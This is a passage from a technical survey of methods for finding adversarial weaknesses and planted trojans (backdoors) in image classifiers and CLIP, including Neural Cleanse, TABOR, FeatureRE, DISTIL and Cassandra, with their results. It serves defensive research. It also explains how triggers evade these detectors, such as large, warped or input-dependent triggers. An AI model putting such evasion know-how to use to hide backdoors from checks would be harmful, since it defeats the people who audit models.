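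A much larger experiment covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each source class, the researchers chose as targets the five classes that the network most confused with it, for a total of 5,000 attacks. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of images classified as the target class with the patch, minus the share without it. This prevents a patch from getting credit for images that the network already misclassified. They also ran 100 attacks between unrelated classes, from clothing to traffic:

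| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Attacks whose best patch reached 50% | 963 (19.3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Attacks in which some patch fooled the network on at least one image | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is the least informative. Each attack tried ten patches on 50 source images, and one success among those 500 combinations is enough to count. Similar classes are also easy to confuse. The successes at the 50% level are more useful, partly because the 3,451 patches belong to 963 attacks. That is about 3.6 patches per attack, which gives a person several photographs to compare when looking for a common feature.

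These counts are probably somewhat too high. The researchers reported success on the same 50 photographs that the program used to choose the best ten patches, which favors patches that did well by luck. A patch that works on 40% of photographs in general would succeed on at least 25 of 50 about one time in ten.

As a control, the researchers cut patches from the center of target-class photographs and screened them in the same proportion. Of these patches, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's. Pasting in part of a carton is therefore a better way to make the network answer "carton", but it hardly exposes a fault, because the picture then really contains part of a carton. SNAFUE's patches come from images in which the network doesn't rank the target class among its ten most likely answers, yet they reached that success rate about two-thirds as often. Each patch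 covered about 15% of the image, and the task is hard enough that even a piece of the real target object usually failed.

The control doesn't show whether the embeddings help. To test this, the researchers would have to draw 300 random photographs for each attack, apply the same filter, and keep the best ten. Screening alone would produce some successes, because a patch of this size can cover the feature that distinguishes two similar classes.

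Another of their experiments makes this missing comparison more important. They varied the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 on 100 randomly chosen pairs of classes, and the final photographs were about equally effective. Screening more photographs improved the results. Casper and colleagues suggest that the synthetic patches are redundant, so a few contain the same information as many. That's plausible, but the results would look much the same if the synthetic patches contributed little and the screening accounted for most of the photographs' effectiveness.

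### From clothing to traffic

The clothing experiment addressed the practical concern that a vehicle's vision system might fail to recognize a pedestrian because of an unusual combination of ordinary features. The researchers used ten kinds of clothing as source classes, since clothing usually appears with people, and ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs, as targets.

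The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source images, so the network has weaknesses between these classes. But only one of the 1,000 photographs the program selected worked on at least half of the source images. The researchers say this could be a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general.

A rough calculation shows why the task is so much harder. The network averages its last latents over all positions in the image before it computes the class scores, so a patch that covers 15% of the image contributes about 15% of what it would contribute if it filled the image. Suppose "jersey" leads "fire engine" by 10 points in the original photograph. The other 85% of the image still gives "jersey" a lead of 8.5 points, so the patch by itself would have to favor "fire engine" by about 57 points. A lead of 5.7 points would be enough for two similar classes that are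 1 point apart.

The classifier would probably rank "fire engine" among the ten most likely classes for a photograph that favors it that strongly, so step 4 would exclude the photograph. Synthetic patches don't have to pass this filter, which removes patches that resemble the target class, so the filter may explain part of the difference between synthetic and natural patches. Repeating these 100 attacks without the filter would show how much.

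The rest could come from patterns in the synthetic patches that photographs don't contain. The clothing results are therefore a reason not to trust a description of a synthetic patch until someone has tested the description on natural images.

### Biased data and shared features

In the SNAFUE experiments, pasting photographs of cats into photographs of envelopes made the network misclassify the envelopes as cartons. This is probably because people photograph cats sitting in cardboard boxes, so a cat makes "carton" more likely in the training data. Similarly, pasting in photographs of young children made the network misclassify bicycles built for two as tricycles. The network learned associations that helped it predict the training labels, and the errors come from the choice of training photographs.

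The researchers attribute other errors to faults in the representation that the network learned. Black and white birds made it output "killer whale", parallel lines "spatula", and red or orange cars "fiddler crab". Since there is no reason to think that killer whales often appear with such birds, the network probably uses some of the same latents for both because of their coloring, and this seldom causes errors on ordinary photographs.

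The same distinction applies to the earlier attacks. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training data contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, which would be a bias in the data. The baseball attack worked because of a fault in the representation, where one feature responded to both stitching and teeth.

The two kinds of fault may need different repairs. If the network associates cats with cartons, one could collect photographs of cartons without cats, or of cats with envelopes. A feature shared by birds and whales might disappear in a larger network, or one trained differently, without any change to the data. But the two kinds of fault overlap. If the training set had contained enough pictures of black and white birds beside the source objects, the shared feature would have caused errors during training, and correcting those errors would have pushed the network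 to distinguish birds from whales.

The researchers sorted their examples by eye. Counting the cats in ImageNet's carton photographs would test the first explanation directly. Trying the same patches on separately trained networks, as Mu and Andreas did, would give some evidence about the second.

### What the photographs leave to interpretation

SNAFUE returns ten photographs for each attack but no explanation of why they work, and they can have several things in common. In an attack involving the dog breeds redbone and vizsla, the selected images included brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered. In another, involving damselflies and dragonflies, the photographs had no obvious common feature.

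The filter against the target class can also fail. To make a hippopotamus look like an Indian elephant, the program chose pictures of African elephants. These passed the filter because the network was confident that they showed something else, but an analyst learns from them only that the two kinds of elephant look alike. The program also can't find a harmful feature that no image in the collection contains.

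The researchers also tried to automate the last step, using BLIP, an image captioning model, to describe each of the ten photographs and ChatGPT to summarize the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their coloring, which was probably what mattered. For the parallel lines, ChatGPT reported no clear common theme. Captions name objects first, but the network often seemed to respond to a color or a pattern. The models date from 2022, and newer ones would presumably do better, but a caption would still be a guess until somebody tested it on new images.

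### Agents that generate and test explanations

More recent systems propose explanations and test them without a person. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built SAIA around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also process images. The user names an object, and SAIA looks for other visual attributes that affect how strongly a vision model detects it. SAIA writes short programs that retrieve the highest-scoring images from a dataset, generate new images or edit existing ones, and record the vision model's scores.

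When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a second copy of Claude writes prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets show the object, but only one has the attribute that supposedly matters. An image generator makes the pictures, and the vision model scores them. If the average scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round. In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model detected teddy bears in educational settings. It then found that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bears, and revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

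The researchers tested SAIA on 130 vision models that they had built with 18 types of known dependency. Each combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the detector's score when a chosen attribute, such as a beach in the background, was missing. GPT-4 then compared pairs of explanations and judged SAIA's closer to the truth than a simpler method's in roughly 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

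A smaller test used ten models with two attributes each. Five responded strongly only when both attributes were present, and SAIA identified both in four of them, while a similar agent that didn't check its conclusions never did. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both in just one of those models. The researchers think it stopped after finding the first. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding hidden failures, because either of two attributes can often cause such a failure. If a network recognizes a fly by its wings or by colored balls, every test without the balls will support the explanation "wings".

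SAIA also found dependencies in models that people use. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and to scientists in traditional laboratories. A version of YOLOv8 trained for driving relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This result is more relevant to the practical concern about vehicles than the clothing experiment, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a missed pedestrian, and the test pictures were synthetic. SAIA was also less accurate on dependencies that are rare in reality, such as an apron detector that favors men, perhaps because the language model tends to propose explanations that sound likely.

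*GH-ESD* (2025), a method from Apple, also starts from proposed explanations, but it looks for errors on existing images, so it doesn't have to paste or generate anything. A language model suggests conditions under which an object detector might fail. A vision-language model finds the objects that meet each condition, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. The method can find only failures that already occur in the data, under conditions the language model suggests.

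*DASH* (2025), the closest successor to SNAFUE, searches a much larger collection for whole photographs that cause errors without any pasting. It looks for pictures in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there, such as a dining table. It first optimizes the latents of a diffusion model to produce an image in which the vision-language model reports a table but an object detector finds none. It then retrieves similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, and keeps those that cause the same error. Finally, it searches for images similar to these photographs to check whether the error extends to more images of the same kind, and groups the results by similarity.

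This avoids two of SNAFUE's problems. A collection of that size is more likely to contain the harmful feature, and because the photographs are unaltered, no pasted object can have hidden something important. But the program relies on the object detector to determine what counts as an error. If the detector misses a small table in the picture, a correct answer will be counted as a failure, and if both models mistake the same thing for a table, the program will discard a real error.

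## Reconstructing a hidden trigger with Neural Cleanse and its successors

Researchers can plant a trojan in a network and check whether a tool recovers its trigger. They can't check SNAFUE's photographs against a known answer in this way, because nobody planted the weaknesses it looks for. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the form of trigger inversion that most later methods modify. The defender has the trained network and some correctly labeled clean images, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a trojan at all. For each class, the program looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a trojan.

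### The smallest mask for each class

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which has a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The program adds the trigger to an image x like this:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a class t, the program then solves

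minimize the average of [ −log P(t | x′) ] over clean images x + λ × (sum of the values in m)

The first term pushes all the images toward class t, and the second keeps the mask small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the candidate sends more than 99% of the images to class t. A mask's size is the sum of its values, so an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16.

This search is a universal adversarial attack. It differs from the patch attack of Brown and colleagues mainly in that the optimization chooses the patch's shape and position, and penalizes a larger area instead of fixing the area in advance. Universal perturbations work on many images, although Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish trojans from adversarial attacks on the grounds that an attack works on only one. The search therefore succeeds on clean networks too, because if nothing smaller works, it can cover most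 of the photograph with something that resembles class t. The evidence for a trojan is therefore that the mask is small, not just that the search found a pattern that works.

A trojan makes the mask small because it acts as a shortcut. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the sign, but in a trojaned network the trigger does this for almost any image. The trigger is therefore one solution to the problem, which gives

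smallest mask for the target class ≤ size of the trigger ≪ smallest mask for any other class

The first part holds by definition, as long as the trigger works on nearly every image and the optimization finds the minimum. The second part is an assumption that fails if the attacker uses a large trigger or the network has a natural vulnerability that needs an equally small mask.

### Testing for an outlier

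The program needs a rule for when a mask is abnormally small. Suppose a network has ten classes and the search returns masks of these sizes:

12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75

The median is 67. The distances from the median are 55, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gives 6.67. The first class then has an anomaly index of 55 / 6.67 ≈ 8.2. The threshold is 2, so the program reports a trojan that targets this class. The next smallest mask, 60, has an index of only 1.0.

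An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because a single extreme value affects it much more than it affects a median. The small mask would raise the standard deviation to about 17 and pull the mean down to 62.2, so the first class would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

A clean network with many classes can easily exceed the threshold by chance. If mask sizes were normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of having a mask small enough to score above 2. With 43 classes, at least one would do so about 63% of the time. The clean networks in the original tests caused no false alarms, even with more than 1,000 classes, so they evidently had few unusually small masks. Other clean networks may have more.

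### The first six trojans

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained four networks with poisoned data, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, which covered roughly 1% of the image. They also tested two face recognition networks that other researchers had trojaned with Trojan Attack, a method that designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the network to respond to it. The triggers in those two networks, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

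All six trojaned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The program found the right target class every time, although it also flagged 23 innocent classes in one face recognition network and one in another. Six trojans are a small sample, but the sizes of the reconstructions are informative:

| Network | Classes | Size of real trigger | Size of reconstructed mask |
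|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four networks, the reconstruction appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the trigger, apart from missing pixels and some stray colors. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. All six reconstructions still caused at least 97.5% of images to be classified as the target class. A network doesn't necessarily learn the exact trigger it was trained on, and the penalty on the mask removes every pixel that isn't needed to cause the misclassification.

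The group then compared the activations of the neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. In the digit network, they averaged 1.19 on clean images, 4.74 with the real trigger and 4.20 with the reconstruction. In the network with the square Trojan Attack trigger, they averaged 2.14, 17.11 and 8.10, so the reconstruction activated the same neurons only about half as strongly as the real trigger. An analyst using that reconstruction would have known that the network had a trojan and which class it targeted, but would have had the wrong idea of what to look for in a photograph.

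### Removing the trojan

Even a reconstruction that nobody can describe can help repair a network. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried three ways of using the reconstruction. One is a filter that rejects any input that strongly activates the trojan's neurons. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of the triggered images in the four networks with white squares, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack networks.

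Another repair is pruning, which sets the output of those neurons to zero. Pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer of the traffic sign network nearly eliminated the trojan and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, the same amount of pruning cut the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender could have measured only the first rate, and would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

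The third method, unlearning, did best. The researchers added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of a set of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the set once. The real trigger then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time in all six networks, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. After training on clean images alone, the white squares still worked more than 93% of the time, so removing them required the reconstruction. But clean images alone cut the success of the two Trojan Attack triggers to 10.91% and 0%, so repairing those two networks is weak evidence that the search had reconstructed their triggers correctly.

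### What TABOR added

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, studied the wrong answers that this kind of search returns. In traffic sign networks, some wrong candidates were scattered over the image or covered too much of it, and some compact ones covered the sign itself. Others overlapped with the real trigger but were larger. The group added four penalties to the loss, which grow when

- the mask is large, or the pattern has color outside the mask;
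- neighboring values differ a lot, as they do in a scattered mask;
- the network can't recognize the original object once the masked area is blank, which happens when the mask hides the object;
- the candidate, shown alone on a blank background, fails to produce the target class.

The last penalty comes from feature attribution. If the trigger causes the classification, it should produce the same classification without the photograph, so pixels that contribute nothing can be removed.

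Guo and colleagues also replaced the mask size in the outlier test with a score:

log(share of the image covered) + log(roughness) − log(success rate) − log(accuracy with the masked area blank) − log(success rate of the candidate alone)

A low score suggests a trigger. Halving a pattern's area lowers the score as much as doubling its success rate does, so a tiny pattern that rarely works no longer looks like a trigger.

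The TABOR paper reports tests on networks trained with squares and Firefox logos as triggers, in different sizes and corners. TABOR correctly decided whether each network had a trojan, though it typically also flagged some classes that the trojan did not target. Neural Cleanse often missed the trojan, which is odd because Wang, Yao and colleagues had used it to detect white squares of similar sizes in the same traffic sign data. Differences in tuning may explain this.

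The reconstructions improved more clearly. When the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of the traffic signs, 87% of TABOR's mask lay on it, compared with 19% for Neural Cleanse. But for the Firefox logos on ImageNet photographs, TABOR never recovered more than about 27% of the logo's area, which may not be enough to find the trigger by eye.

TABOR's gains also depend on an assumption about where attackers put triggers. It considers only simple shapes and symbols near the corners, because a trigger in the middle might hide the object, and it counts natural vulnerabilities as false alarms. These choices are reasonable for checking whether a supplier tampered with the network, but an analyst looking for every way the network can fail would rather keep some of the candidates that TABOR discards.

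### Triggers that a small mask can't represent

The outlier test fails when the trigger is large. If the first mask in the example had size 60 instead of 12, its anomaly index would be 1.0. In the traffic sign network, Wang, Yao and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. In the network that recognizes 1,283 faces, they detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image, because the classes without a trigger needed larger masks.

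A similar problem arises when many classes in one network have triggers, because small masks are then no longer unusual. Detection in the traffic sign network became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger, although the reconstructed triggers were still recognizable. If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. The group planted nine white squares as triggers for one class and needed three rounds of searching and unlearning to bring the success rate of every trigger below 5%.

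A search over images of all classes may also miss a class-universal trigger. The remedy is to search separately for each pair of source and target classes, which requires 1,806 searches instead of 43 for the traffic signs. Reese and colleagues add that inversion can work poorly when the attacker makes the trigger indistinguishable from patterns in ordinary data.

Some triggers have no fixed pattern, so a single mask and pattern cannot represent them. An attack called WaNet warps the whole image slightly, so the change at each pixel depends on the photograph. A color filter also changes every pixel, and input-dependent attacks compute a new trigger for each image. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, compared methods on several kinds of trojan that work on images of any class. Neural Cleanse averaged 55.0% accuracy and TABOR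 averaged 60.2%, while guessing would average 50% if half of the networks were clean. Attackers who know which detector they face can also train a network to make its trigger harder to reconstruct, though this usually makes the trojan less reliable.

### Inverting the trigger in the network's latents

A trigger that looks different on every photograph must still have a consistent effect somewhere in the network, because the network gives all the triggered photographs the same label. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for this effect in the last convolutional layer. In six kinds of trojaned network, the activations most responsible for the trojan were similar on most triggered images, whatever else the images showed.

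Their method, FeatureRE, therefore puts the mask on the latents. Let a be the latents of a clean image, and let B be the rest of the network, which turns latents into an answer. FeatureRE looks for a mask m and a pattern t, both now lists of latents, that

minimize the average error of B( (1 − m) × a + m × t ) on the target class

This alone would be too easy, because an optimizer can set latents to values that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, that alters images, and takes t from the average latents of the altered images. It also limits how much F can change each image, keeps the masked latents similar across altered images, and restricts the mask to at most about 5% of the latents. If the pattern sends more than 80% of images to the target class, the program reports a trojan.

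With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of networks correctly on average, while TABOR was 35 points lower. For color filters, WaNet and input-dependent triggers on CIFAR-10, FeatureRE reached 93% to 95%, compared with 50% to 53% for TABOR. Each figure comes from 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks.

FeatureRE's output is harder to use as an explanation than Neural Cleanse's. Neural Cleanse returns a picture of a patch, whereas FeatureRE returns a list of latents and a network, F, that alters photographs. An analyst can compare photographs before and after the alteration and might recognize a color filter that way. But F may make a different change from the attacker's, because the method only requires it to have the same effect on the latents.

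### Separating a trigger from a class's own features

Inversion can also go wrong when a class is easy to reach without a trojan. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, give the argument for a linear classifier. Suppose its weights are (5, 0) for an innocent class and (3, 2) for the trojan's target class, where the first weight is for features in the class's own images and the second is for the trigger. The highest possible score for an input of length 1 is the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for the innocent class and about 3.6 for the target, so the innocent class looks more suspicious. If the search can use only directions at right angles to the class's own images, the highest scores become 0 and 2, and the target class looks more suspicious.

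For deep networks, the group uses ten clean images per class to learn which latents the class normally depends on, then penalizes candidate triggers that produce similar latents during the search. They tested this on several detectors under hard conditions, with the attacker poisoning as few training images as possible. They counted a detection only if the program also named the right target class.

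On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 26% to 54% for WaNet and from 44% to 74% for an input-dependent trigger. It did little to reduce false alarms, which occurred in 28% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks without the penalty and 30% with it. On a 40-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, the penalty reduced the false alarm rate from 90% to 72%, which is still too high for the detector to be useful to a buyer.

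Yang and colleagues got their best results by adding the penalty to the MMBD detector. MMBD synthesizes an input that makes one class's score exceed all the others by as much as possible, instead of starting from photographs. With the penalty, it gave false alarms in 4% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 12% on Tiny-ImageNet, but it found only 20% of the WaNet trojans that worked on a single source class.

The study also shows how much published detection rates depend on the attack's settings. UNICORN, a more general inversion method, had detected 95% of patch trojans when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1%, it detected 54%, although the trojans still worked.

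### Searching with a diffusion model

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, argue that searches over pixels often return adversarial noise instead of a trigger. Since such noise also fools clean networks, it can't distinguish them from trojaned ones. Their solution resembles the generator patches of Casper and colleagues. They start a diffusion model from random noise, and at each denoising step they push the image in the direction that increases

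log P(target class | image) − log P(source class | image)

The method adds fresh random noise at every step to discourage fragile patterns, and it needs no clean images to reconstruct the trigger. It then adds the reconstructed trigger to held-out images of the source class and scores the network by how far its confidence in the target class exceeds its confidence in the source class.

Across eleven kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, DISTIL's detection accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 94.9%, compared with 52.0% to 76.4% for Neural Cleanse. The researchers also show reconstructions that they consider close to the real triggers, while earlier methods returned noise. Close reconstructions would matter more for interpretability than the detection rates, but those rates don't measure how closely a reconstruction resembles the real trigger. A diffusion model can also make an accidental pattern look like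 an object.

Comparisons between these methods are also less settled than they look in the tables. The inversion method BTI-DBF scored between 72.6% and 90.5% in the same CIFAR-10 tests. Yang and colleagues found that it flagged every clean network, and they had to add a decision rule before they could use it. A detector that flags every clean network can't score above 50% when half the networks are clean, so the two groups must have set it up differently.

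All of these searches follow gradients, so they need the network's weights. *DeBackdoor* (2025) instead uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes to a candidate trigger and mostly keeps those that help. A defender who can only query the network can therefore run this search.

### Trojans in CLIP

CLIP makes inversion difficult in a new way because it compares an image with any text the user supplies, so there is no fixed list of classes to search. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) first computes one universal perturbation without choosing a target, then checks which label it produces. In a CLIP network with a trojan for "mushroom", the perturbation raised that label's share of the answers by 97 percentage points. The method then searches for a mask and pattern for that label alone, and retrains the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger.

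The repair worked much less well when they used the universal perturbation in place of the reconstructed trigger. Averaged over six attacks, the real triggers still worked 53.21% of the time, compared with 0.13% after the full procedure. Both inputs led to the same wrong answer, but evidently through partly different weaknesses. The researchers say that the reconstruction doesn't have to resemble the real trigger, only to activate the same pathway. The repair also worked on two vision transformers, where it cut the success rate of a strong attack from over 99% to under 0.2% but lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

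*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) addresses a trojan that leaves CLIP's image and text networks untouched. Companies often adapt CLIP to a list of classes by training only a small extra network, which adjusts the text description of each class to suit each image. An attacker can put the trojan in this extra network and use a trigger that changes every pixel by at most 4 brightness steps, so there is no small mask to find.

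CLIP-Inspector therefore fixes the size of the change and compares how well it works. For each of up to 50 candidate classes, it looks for one perturbation within 4 brightness steps that maximizes

average of [ similarity to class c − highest similarity to any other class ]

over 1,000 unlabeled images that show none of the classes. A class is suspicious if its perturbation succeeds often and the optimization reaches a low loss. The program combines the two measures and reports a trojan when one class lies more than 2 standard deviations above the average.

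The group tested 50 adapted networks, ten of them clean, and CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly. Labeling every network "trojaned" would have given 40 correct answers, so a fairer measure is how often a trojaned network gets a higher score than a clean one. This happened 97.3% of the time with CLIP-Inspector and 49.5% with an adapted Neural Cleanse, which is no better than chance. The three errors, one of them a false alarm, occurred on aircraft models, textures and satellite images, where CLIP has trouble telling the classes apart even without a trigger.

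Training on the reconstructed perturbations with correct labels cut the average success of the real triggers from 84.37% to 6.10%, without loss of accuracy. But the perturbations are nearly invisible, so a person can learn little from them except which class the attacker chose. Jindal and colleagues haven't tested the method on triggers that are recognizable objects, the kind a person might be able to describe.

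## What ordinary adversarial attacks reveal about a trojaned network

Trigger inversion builds assumptions about the trigger into the search, such as that its mask is small. In 2020 and 2021, several groups took the simpler approach of running standard adversarial attacks on a suspect network and looking for traces of a trojan in the results. If the trigger is the easiest way to change the network's answer, an attack should tend to find it without any assumptions about what it looks like.

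### Two attacks that should find the same shortcut

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares two attacks on the same network, each run once for every class. The first searches for one universal perturbation that changes the network's predictions on photographs of all other classes, without specifying the new predictions, but doesn't change its predictions on photographs of this class. The second searches for a separate perturbation for each photograph of the other classes that makes the network assign it to this class. Both use a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and penalize large masks.

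Suppose a trigger makes the network classify every image as "airplane". Adding it to cats and trucks changes their labels, while adding it to airplanes changes nothing, so the trigger solves the universal problem for the airplane class. It also solves the per-image problem, because it changes the label of any one cat image to "airplane". In a clean network, the smallest perturbation that changes a cat image's label may depend on details of that photograph, and the universal perturbation is less likely to produce "airplane".

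The program therefore adds each perturbation to the same photograph and computes

similarity = cos(embedding with the universal perturbation, embedding with the photograph's own perturbation)

The similarities were close to 1 for the target class of a trojaned network and scattered around 0 for other classes and for clean networks. A high similarity may be partly due to both attacks causing the network to predict the same class, since a network tends to give images of one class similar embeddings. That would still be informative, because the universal attack could have caused the network to assign the photographs to a different class.

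The group tested 85 trojaned and 85 clean networks, using two to five clean images per class. The triggers were dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks. The program reported a trojan if any class had a median similarity above 0.7. With this threshold, it judged 82 of the trojaned networks and 84 of the clean ones correctly. Neural Cleanse got 48 and 54 right, slightly better than guessing. *TOP* (2021) uses a related sign of a trojan, that perturbations made for one image also work on others.

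The second detector needs no photographs because it can start from random noise. It looks for a mask and pattern that strongly activate the latents just before the class scores, adjusting the weight on each latent as it searches. It then measures how much each class's score has risen. A trojan's target class should stand out because the network has learned to respond to the trigger with unusually high activations.

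In a test on ten trojaned and ten clean networks, this variant had an AUC of 0.99, meaning a randomly chosen trojaned network would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time. In the examples shown, the perturbations of trojaned networks also revealed the shape of the trigger, sometimes in a different color or place, while those of clean networks looked like noise.

Both detectors did worse when the trojan was weak. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked only 30% of the time, and the AUC fell to 0.82 for the first detector and 0.70 for the second.

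### Training a classifier on the perturbations

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Cassandra*, left it to another neural network to find the signs of a trojan. They computed universal perturbations for many trojaned and clean networks, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Each perturbation goes into the classifier as a picture, together with a number that the group calls attack difficulty:

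attack difficulty = size of the perturbation / share of images whose label it changes

A perturbation of size 1,000 has a difficulty of 1,250 if it changes 80% of the labels and about 1,053 if it changes 95%. The group expected trojaned networks to have lower values, because a small trigger can move nearly any image into another class.

This argument has a gap, because a trigger covers few pixels but can change them completely. Cassandra limits either how far each pixel value may move or the total length of the perturbation, and an opaque sticker would often exceed both limits. For the argument to hold, the trojan must also make the network easier to fool with faint changes, and only experiments can show whether it does.

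The experiments suggest that it often does. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Cassandra*, reported these accuracies, some of them on traffic sign networks from TrojAI, the US research program on trojans:

| Networks tested | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| TrojAI Round 0 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 92.0% | 74.0% |

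On Round 0, a single perturbation per network gave 77.5% accuracy. Computing ten perturbations from different batches of images raised this to 85.0%, and adding attack difficulty raised it to 90.0%. Using two kinds of size limit produced the rest of the gain. Most of the information was therefore in the perturbation's pattern, but an analyst would have to explain a second neural network to learn which parts of the pattern indicated a trojan.

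The 2021 version used 500 clean images per network, or none in a variant that starts from noise. It checked a TrojAI network in about 300 seconds, compared with 1,432 for Neural Cleanse, partly because it doesn't need a separate search for every class. Most of the effort goes into assembling a large training set of trojaned and clean networks beforehand, and the suspect network should resemble them. When the group trained the classifier on some network designs and tested it on others, average accuracy fell by between 6.4% and 14.7%, depending on the dataset.

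Cassandra can also identify the target class. If its classifier detects a trojan, it runs a quick targeted attack for each class and looks for one whose attack difficulty is unusual. In the 2020 tests, this identified the right class for 88.1% of the networks in Round 1, compared with 70.0% without the classifier's result.

### Averaging adversarial examples

In *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, Borji (2020) trained a clean network on handwritten digits, then planted a trojan by training it further on 2,000 images of one digit, each with a small C-shaped patch and the label of another digit. He attacked both the clean and trojaned networks, starting from real digits, white noise or a blank image. He then averaged all the adversarial images that a network assigned to the same digit and compared the two networks' averages.

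Averaging helps because the differences between perturbations tend to cancel out, while a trigger in a fixed place remains. If the differences are independent, averaging 1,000 images shrinks them by a factor of about 32. In the network trained to classify an 8 with a patch as a 9, the average image for "9" was bright where the patch had been. The clean network's average had no such spot, and the averages for the other digits looked much the same in both networks. When Borji placed the patches at random during training, C-shaped marks appeared all over the average for "9".

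A second version lowers one digit's score while raising another's, and produces an average for every pair of digits. This can show which digit the attacker started from as well as the target.

The comparison was easy, though, because Borji made the trojaned network by training the clean one further, so the two differed only in that training. A buyer who trained a separate reference network would also see other differences and have to decide which ones mattered. Fainter triggers, such as doubling the brightness of the digit, gave unclear results, but those trojans also rarely worked. Borji presented the study as a proof of concept and wrote that photographs would need further work. Objects in photographs appear in different places and sizes, so a simple average would probably blur whatever the perturbations have in common.

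### Smoothing the classifier before attacking it

In an ordinary network, the noise in a perturbation can hide a trigger's pattern even if the attack has found it. Adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients, but retraining the suspect network might remove the trojan. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, avoided retraining by changing how they ran the network. They added random noise to the input, removed it with a separate denoising network D, and passed the result to the suspect classifier f:

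smoothed answer for x = the class that f(D(x + noise)) gives most often

The attack then follows a gradient averaged over 16 noisy copies of the image. Suppose the gradient at one pixel has a consistent part of 1 and an accidental part that varies between copies with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging 16 copies reduces that standard deviation to about 1. Responses that depend on exact pixel values mostly cancel, while a response to a broad patch of color remains. The denoiser matters because the classifier never learned to handle noisy images. Without the denoiser, the group saw no obvious pattern.

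They first trained classifiers to distinguish pandas from airplanes, with a trojan that made them label pandas as airplanes when a trigger was present. One trigger was a small square of random colors and another was a picture of Hello Kitty. After smoothing, the adversarial pandas contained dense spots of color, which were much rarer when the group attacked a clean classifier. The spots mostly matched the colors of the trigger, except when the trigger was random noise. An analyst would have learned to be suspicious of those colors, but not that the trigger depicted something like Hello Kitty.

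A black and white trigger was harder to find because pandas have the same colors. The adversarial images had no distinct spots, but their black regions tended to have straight horizontal or vertical edges like the trigger's. Someone who didn't know the trigger could easily overlook this.

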